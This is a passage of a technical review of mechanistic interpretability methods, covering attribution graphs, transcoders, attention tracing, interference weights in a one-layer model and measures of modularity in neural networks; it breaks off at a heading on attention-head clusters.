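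For some prompts, the model does separate calculations in parallel. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of "36" left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for the 9 led to 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so this explanation is incomplete.

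### Pruning and the size of the graphs

Unpruned graphs are far too large to read. With 235 active features at each of 20 positions, a prompt has 4,700 feature nodes. If these are spread evenly over the layers, then in more than five million pairs, one feature comes before the other and could affect it. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

To prune a graph, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to one. They then calculate each node's total influence on the output, using the matrix formula for summing over all paths. They keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, then do the same for edges with a cut-off of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the method uses absolute values, two large contributions that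 cancel each other both count as influential.

A completeness score measures what remains after pruning. It averages, across nodes, the share of incoming influence that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as error nodes. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs on another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

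| Influence cut-off | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can examine 55 nodes, but a graph that size can contain more than 100,000 paths if its nodes are densely connected. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The published diagrams are simpler still, since the researchers merge nodes into supernodes and omit parts they consider uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. They did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, and they found no automatic way to form supernodes that worked in every case. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step by clustering nodes by their attributions and writing a description of each cluster. Its experiments use the neuron-based tracing method of Arora and colleagues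 instead of transcoders.

### Why the paths are short

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths than per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output, weighted by influence, had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

Much of the difference comes from repetition. In many models the residual stream grows with depth, so the model has to keep amplifying information for it to stay noticeable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces this chain with first-layer features that write to all the later layers.

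The shorter paths in the cross-layer graph are easier to read, but they can leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, some of the shortening comes from the substitute model rather than from simplicity in the original.

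The training loss encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, so where tanh is still nearly linear, the feature adds about half as much to the loss as four separate features would. Where tanh has levelled off, the extra vectors add almost nothing to the loss.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a two-layer network built by hand to check whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer does the preliminary computation for the two comparisons, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Its graph would therefore show one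 step, although the network takes two. The paper also finds prompts on which the two kinds of transcoder suggest very different explanations of a real language model. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases, so either explanation could be wrong.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Completeness scores each step separately. The replacement score, a stricter measure, traces all the influence on the output back to its sources. Error nodes have no inputs, so each trace ends at either an error node or an input token, and the score is the share of influence that ends at tokens. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence along three-step chains can be traced to the prompt.

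On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Errors can enter at more points in the long per-layer chains, so shorter paths raise the replacement score even when each step is about as accurate.

These scores only describe how much of the graph consists of features. To check the graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The ranking of these effects by size correlated at 0.72 with the ranking that the graphs predicted, where 1 is perfect agreement. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar check to attribution graphs of image-generating transformers and reports median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 for three models.

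A correlation of 0.72 means a graph is a good guide to which features to test. It doesn't show that the predicted effects have the right size or sign, because the comparison uses rankings of absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also made the same small change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity gradually declined with each further layer, and the sizes of the changes came to differ drastically. Explanations that depend on long chains of features are therefore less reliable than those with one or two steps.

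Later training methods have improved the scores slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps exactly 360 features active per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and their division among the layers is learned during training. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, received 12 to 14 each, while the last layer received fewer than one on average. On 100 prompts, the replacement score was 0.617 and completeness was 0.902, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for a transcoder of the older type with 452 active features.

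The new transcoder still left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of available features reduced this share by about 11%, and doubling the number of active ones reduced it by about 9%. If these trends held far beyond the tested range, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features or 200 times as many active ones. The missing computation therefore doesn't seem to consist of a few features that a slightly larger transcoder would find.

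### Features that turn out to be neurons

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons can form small circuits, which raised the question of what transcoders add. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single neuron, reading and writing nearly the same directions as that neuron. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. They were much less common in early layers.

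The other features were less stable. When transcoders were trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points, about 30% of the features in a 32,000-feature transcoder had a close match in another run. With a million features, only about 2% did, although these accounted for 14% of all activations. Most of the matching features in the smaller transcoders were copies of neurons, as were nearly half of those in the largest. Two researchers could therefore get graphs with quite different nodes for the same prompt and model.

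Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and trained a single matrix to correct their combined output. The resulting models matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite reproducing the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders capture may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour. Transcoders were still better at representing specific two-word phrases, and some of them had higher replacement scores than neurons at the same level of sparsity.

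### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. The examples they describe in detail come from that quarter, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One success is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses the intermediate step, but a complete explanation would also have to include the shortcut.

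Error nodes can hide the computation. When a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher must know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph contains only features that were on. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works only if someone already suspects what is missing, because otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

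Explaining one prompt may also reveal little about the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes the word was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Graphs of two similar predictions can therefore have different nodes even if the model processes both in much the same way.

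### What fixed attention patterns hide

As in path expansion, fixing the attention patterns hides why a head attended where it did. This may be why "National" seems to have almost no influence in the "DAG" graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

Sometimes this omission leaves nothing useful. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows features for the first "Sally" promoting the output "Sally", which only means that the model copied the name. It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model picked that word to copy.

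A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. When Haiku chooses between (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865 as the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Explaining attention is harder because a head's attention score depends on two positions at once. Suppose the residual stream at the position that is attending is a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the stream at the position it may attend to is a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ. The score is then

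Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

where W is the head's QK matrix, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each contribution belongs to a pair of features. With 235 active features at each position, there are 55,225 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, which makes about 11.6 million contributions per head. Doubling the number of active features would quadruple that number.

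### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part four months after the original method. They calculate how much each pair of features contributes to a head's attention score and list the largest contributions. They also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. But splitting an edge among its paths through attention quickly becomes impractical as the number of layers between the two features grows, because there are too many paths.

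They solve this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and allowing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then involve several heads in parallel, but never a chain of heads, so its contributions are easy to separate. However, every path must now pass through every layer, so the graph loses the short paths that cross-layer transcoders provide. Edges through MLPs are also no longer linear, so they may hold only for the exact prompt.

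For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching against the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for aunts. They had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads took over when some stopped attending. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many edits were enough.

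A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" suggests that the pairs of features that matter can form a few groups. Features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' names matched each other, but the two groups interacted little. The researchers call this two-group description a drastic simplification because several other kinds of pairs also contributed.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's answer. The researchers could only partly trace how the model determined which option was correct, because error nodes again hid many of the inputs.

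In another example, a graph that added all heads together would hide the mechanism. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" feed the answer in both cases, so they don't explain the difference on their own. One set of heads carries the information when the colour fits, and a different set carries it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed "yes" to "no".

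The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. How much attention a head gives a token also depends on the scores of other tokens, so a token may receive most of it only because another token's score is low. The pair contributions include negative ones, which lower a score, but researchers still have to look through the contributions by hand to find which mattered.

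Newer methods try to make attention easier to describe. In April 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released what it calls complete replacement models, which replace attention with sparse, low-rank units and MLPs with transcoders. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can generate graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which these units are nodes, each with a list of the features and feature pairs that most affect where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret. A head's score is high when the two positions align in one of these parts, so a researcher may be able to examine a few parts instead of thousands of feature pairs.

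Extra training that makes a model's attention sparse can also reduce the number of pairs of token positions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), GPT-2 with this training needed 16.1 times fewer pairs than the ordinary model to account for 90% of an average edge.

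## Reading a model's weights for all inputs at once

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. Combining the graphs for every kind of prompt might not give a small description of the whole model, for the same reason that combining small circuits for every task might not. If each prompt used a random 1,000 of a million links, 5,000 prompts would together use more than 99% of them.

### How much different prompts share

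Small changes in wording can greatly change a circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences came from several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Templates also affected the circuits for two other tasks and in a second model. People can phrase a task in any number of ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

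*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four tasks into 32 variants and finds a circuit for each. Circuits from one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. The median overlap among top edges was 45% for pairs of circuits that failed on each other's variants and 54% for pairs that worked on each other's variants, so overlap is a weak guide to whether two circuits do the same thing.

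Circuits with different edges can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of unrelated tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Adding up all the edges would have greatly overstated the number of mechanisms. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' findings, because changing a template may change the computation more than changing the tokens does.

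The amount of sharing also depends on whether one compares heads or the signals they receive. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the heads it identified for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. But in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested the "Mary and John" task in several languages and found that models reused the same heads but often sent them signals specific to one language. A small set of shared heads can therefore perform many separate functions.

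Training a model so that most of its weights are zero might force it to use the same circuit for different prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) describes the circuits in such models as global. When Wu and colleagues tested these models, they found that the models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did the overlap between different tasks, so the models may have just been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

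### Virtual weights and interference

Instead of combining many prompts, a researcher can read the weights, which are the same for every input. Suppose one transcoder feature writes the vector d to the residual stream and a later feature reads the direction e. The virtual weight between them is

V = e · d

If the earlier feature has activation a, it adds aV to the later feature's input, and only a changes with the prompt. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* introduced this separation of prompt-dependent and fixed factors for circuits through MLPs. In a cross-layer transcoder, d is the sum of everything the earlier feature writes before the later one reads. V covers only the direct route through the residual stream. The strength of routes through attention heads also depends on where the heads attend, which changes with the prompt.

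This is difficult because nearly every pair of features has a virtual weight, whether or not the computation requires one. In the earlier example, copying the three features that share a plane takes only three links, but their virtual weights form a 3 × 3 table. The weight is 1 between each feature and its own copy, and −½ for the other six pairs. Those six are interference weights, which exist only because the features overlap.

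Interference weights can be larger than useful ones. Two random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional stream typically have a dot product of about 1/√256, or 0.06, in magnitude. But 4,096 earlier features and 4,096 later ones form 16.8 million pairs, and the largest dot product among them would be about 0.33, so a useful weight of 0.2 would be hard to pick out.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in small networks where they knew which links were useful. One network had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, so it needed 100 links but had 10,000 virtual weights. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. In a more complex network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so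 no size cut-off could separate them.

A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the model's loss rises. Olah and colleagues consider it impractical to test every weight in a large model this way. The 30 million features of the largest Haiku transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs.

### Readable links for arithmetic

Ameisen and colleagues ran into interference when they tried to read the virtual weights of their 18-layer model. One feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

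They got clearer results by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature i is when the later feature j is active:

Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E is the average over many tokens. This score, called TWERA, is zero for features that are never active together, and it made many more of the game feature's top links understandable. However, a tiny weight can rank highly if its features are often active together. The score also misses inhibition when one feature always keeps another switched off, because the two are then never active together.

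Arithmetic gave the most readable links. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the links between these features made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed features that promote answers ending in 5, as do features for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8. A few links outside arithmetic also made sense, such as those from features for particular kinds of harm to a general "harmful request" feature. But the researchers found most global links difficult to understand, partly because virtual weights leave out the routes through attention.

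Arithmetic is an unusually easy case. Keeping only the features used for sums removes much of the interference in advance. Researchers could also plot each feature's response to every possible sum, which they can't do for ordinary text. When they labelled the arithmetic features from text examples alone, they made many mistakes, such as mistaking a feature for "6 + 9" for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. The readable links cover only sums, a tiny part of what Haiku can do.

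Weights can sometimes reveal what a single feature responds to. *Circuit Insights* (2025) derives descriptions of transcoder features from weights and checks them. The descriptions passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Most of these features respond to particular tokens. Features that depend on context are harder to describe from weights.

### Every direct link in a one-layer model

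In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a model small enough that they could score every virtual weight. It has one layer, with four heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's errors. The model has no normalisation step, so the virtual weights are exact products of its matrices.

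The model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 logits, one for each token. Writing out every link gives 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters.

| Link | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Input to feature, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
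| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Pairs of inputs, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate it with a formula based on Fisher information:

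effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, p lists the predicted probabilities, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The result approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, which is correct because the predictions don't change.

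For a weight w from an input token to the logit of one possible next token, the formula becomes ½ w² p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that next token. This is averaged over the training text and counted as zero wherever the input token is absent. If w is 0.2 and p is 0.5, the effect is 0.005. If p is 0.0001, the effect is about 0.000002, or 2,500 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

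Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ))

when some other token comes next, and by w more than this when the promoted token does. If w is positive, the logarithm is negative. A positive weight therefore does harm whenever the token it promotes doesn't come next, and it helps on average only if that token comes next often enough.

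In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top few and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

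The size of a weight isn't always misleading. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But reading one kind of link at a time can mislead even when the weights are large. Positions appeared to be the main positive input to a feature for line breaks, but they reach it both directly and through the attention heads, and the two contributions largely cancel.

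### How many of the weights matter

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, a 1% rise in perplexity, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. When they kept only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

Estimating helpfulness takes far more computation, so they did it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the sampled weights helped. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights made up tens of percent of the sample. The table converts the shares into numbers of weights for the whole model.

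| Weights kept | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All that help on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| After removing the least effective 70% | 30% | 99 million |
| After removing the least effective 85% | 15% | 50 million |
| Enough for 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Enough for 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8.1 million |

The last two rows add up the benefits of individual weights. Turner and colleagues did not build and test models with only those weights, and removing many at once could have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. Still, the estimates show strong concentration, with 90% of the benefit in 1 of every 41 weights. That is 8.1 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and reaching 99% takes another 37 million.

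These are only the direct links of a single layer. A deeper model would also have links between layers, and chains of links.

Interference seems to make the weights hard to read more than it hurts the model's performance. In the sample, the harmful weights did only about 8% as much harm as the helpful weights did good. The most effective weights were all helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Deleting every harmful weight would still leave too many helpful ones for a short description.

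### A better basis or a dense computation

Turner and colleagues think the remaining density comes mainly from how they wrote the model out. The same computation can take many links in one set of units and few in another. Suppose each of 1,000 word-ending tokens makes the same 1,000 word-starting tokens more likely by an equal amount. Linking every pair of tokens directly takes a million links. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second.

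There is some reason to expect such savings. The 331 million virtual weights come from multiplying matrices, including the transcoder's, that have about 5 million entries in total, so the weights can't all be independent. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the four heads probably do too.

But a shorter list of numbers may not be readable, and nobody has found the better basis. The computation may be dense because much of what the model has learned is irregular. Which fragments can follow "IN" depends partly on the spelling of particular words, and no small set of categories can capture all of that. Adler and Shavit's lower bound shows this for functions without any pattern, which have no short description in any units. Turner and colleagues tested only one basis, so their results fit either view. A basis that kept the loss low with a few thousand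 links would be strong evidence for their view.

Another approach is to train the units to have few connections. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders*, notes that features trained in the usual way tend to depend slightly on a long tail of earlier features, and these weak links can add up to a large effect. Drori trained transcoders for a six-layer model while learning which virtual weights to set to zero. In a version with about 100 connections per feature, the connections often made sense. But the transcoders reproduced the model poorly and many features stopped being used, so the experiment gives little evidence about how sparse the model could be.

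The choice of units can inflate the number of links. For example, a later feature that should depend on "animal" may instead need separate links to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds more. Replacing these specific features with a single "animal" feature would shorten the list, but the model may need them in other contexts.

### Whether a compact explanation is possible

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large models have explanations short enough to be useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If one existed, they argue, it should also be possible to make the model itself far smaller. They add that much of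 a model's complexity handles unusual cases where no simple rule works, and that a summary would leave out these cases, where the risks often lie.

The argument is strong against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against other kinds of explanation. A long description can still be usable if people can consult one part at a time, as they do with an encyclopedia. A short explanation of a mechanism also doesn't imply that the model could be small. For example, "the model looks up the capital of the state" is a short description, but the model still has to store the capitals.

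The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Turner and colleagues estimate that the last tenth of the benefit is spread over far more weights than the first nine tenths. A rare but dangerous behaviour might contribute almost nothing to average helpfulness, so a summary based on averages could easily omit it.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the claim that explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to expect progress, since researchers can record and change anything inside a network, but that access doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in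 Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but even if they are right, those explanations could be very long.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead start from patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can use these patterns to detect or change a trait such as honesty without tracing how the network produces it. To support this approach, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing whole layers.

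Partial knowledge of the links can be useful too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent green. When a model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The TWERA scores explained the difference, because they linked the first feature to features for naming colours and the second to features for numerical colour codes. Suppressing the second feature did change the answer when the model was asked for the code for green.

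They repeated this kind of comparison with ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw each feature's main downstream links. The improvement is modest and the test was small, but the links helped even without a full map of the model.

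Partial knowledge becomes riskier when people use it to predict behaviour on new kinds of prompts. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and tried to use it to promote them in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

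## Measurements of modularity

A list of millions of links would be easier to use if it divided into modules that people could read one at a time. A network has structural modularity if its units form clusters, with strong links inside each cluster and weak links between clusters. It has functional modularity if separate groups of units do separate jobs. Neither kind guarantees the other, because two weakly linked clusters might each do half of every job, and the weights for a single job might be scattered across the network.

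### Scoring a division into clusters

To measure structural modularity, researchers treat the network as a graph, divide its nodes into groups and score the division. Let Aᵢⱼ be the strength of the link between nodes i and j, usually the absolute value of a weight. A node's degree, dᵢ, is the total strength of its links. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut:

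n-cut = Σ W(X) / vol(X)

The n-cut is the sum of W(X)/vol(X) over all groups X, where W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave group X and vol(X) is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. A low n-cut means clear clusters. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of the link ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the link's strength. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that this link leads out of the group.

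The other common score, Newman's Q, compares the links inside groups with what chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m)

Here m is the total strength of all links, and the sum covers only pairs of nodes in the same group. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected link strength between i and j if the links were rewired at random while every node kept its degree. A high Q means that the network has clear clusters.

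For example, six nodes could form two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a link from C to D, with all seven links having strength 1. Each triangle then has three links inside it, one link leaving it and a volume of 7.

| Division | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 | 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36 |
| ABD and CEF | 5/7 + 5/7 = 1.43 | 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) = −0.21 |

Both scores favour the triangles. But a positive Q isn't enough to show that a graph has clusters. A ring of six nodes has none, yet cutting it in half gives a Q of 0.17. Algorithms search for the division with the best score, so they will find one with a positive Q in almost any graph, and the score means little unless it is compared with that of a randomised version of the graph. Louvain, the usual algorithm for maximising Q, can also give a different division each time it runs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of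 Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) therefore runs it 100 times and groups the nodes that most often end up together.

A third measure, the participation coefficient, identifies nodes that connect groups. A node's score is one minus the sum of the squared shares of its links that go to each group. Node C has two thirds of its links in its own triangle and one third in the other, so it scores 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 0.44. Nodes A and B score zero. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses this measure on graphs of correlated activations.

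None of these measures describes what passes along the link between C and D.

### Clusters in the weights of image networks

Filan and colleagues divided each trained image classifier into 12 clusters. As a control, they also clustered copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They made 50 shuffled copies of most networks and 100 copies of each of the largest. The table shows the share of link strength that leaves the average cluster, calculated from their n-cuts.

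| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers, digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Same, with dropout and 90% of weights pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, small photographs, dropout and pruned | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Most of the trained networks had clearer clusters than their shuffled copies, but the differences were often small. The difference for ResNet-50 was about 60 times the standard deviation of its shuffled copies, but only half a percentage point of link strength. Even in the pruned VGG, more than half of the average cluster's link strength goes outside the cluster, so a person couldn't understand these clusters on their own.

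There were also clear exceptions. After pruning, the small convolutional networks had worse clusters than their shuffled copies, and so did the four-layer digit networks trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Those digit networks had an n-cut of 10.06, against 2.72 for their shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues also tested where clusters come from by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to learn, the trained networks were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. But when there were only 3,000 images, which the networks could memorise, each of the ten networks trained without dropout was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies. So clusters come with learning and aren't just a side effect of the training algorithm. But random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so clusters don't show that a network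 has divided its task into parts that make sense to people.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that clusters reflect parallel work. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to report their sum, ignoring the tens. A sensible solution is to read each digit separately and then combine them. The n-cut of these networks was 0.72 lower than that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 lower for networks that saw the same digit class on both sides and only had to name it. With pictures of clothing, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. Training on a mix of two unrelated kinds of image didn't produce clearer clusters than training on the more clustered kind alone.

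### Whether the clusters do separate jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered neurons either by the weights between them or by how strongly their activations correlated. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

The first test was to delete each cluster and measure the loss of accuracy. Unusually many clusters were very important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. Compared with deleting a random group, deleting a typical weight-based cluster did about 1.5 times as much damage in VGG-16 but only about half as much in a smaller VGG.

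They also generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite a whole cluster, the cluster's neurons probably respond to related things. In the two largest VGG networks, weight-based clusters responded about 9–22% more strongly than random groups. Activation-based clusters in the smaller VGG responded about twice as strongly as random groups, but neurons whose activations rise together should be easy to excite together, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

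The clusters did not match the networks' output classes. Deleting a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than deleting a random group did. A cluster may therefore specialise in some visual feature, but there was no sign of clusters devoted to single classes, such as dogs or cars. Hod and colleagues describe their tests as a way to find groups worth studying, because the tests don't show what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

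### Clusters of attention heads

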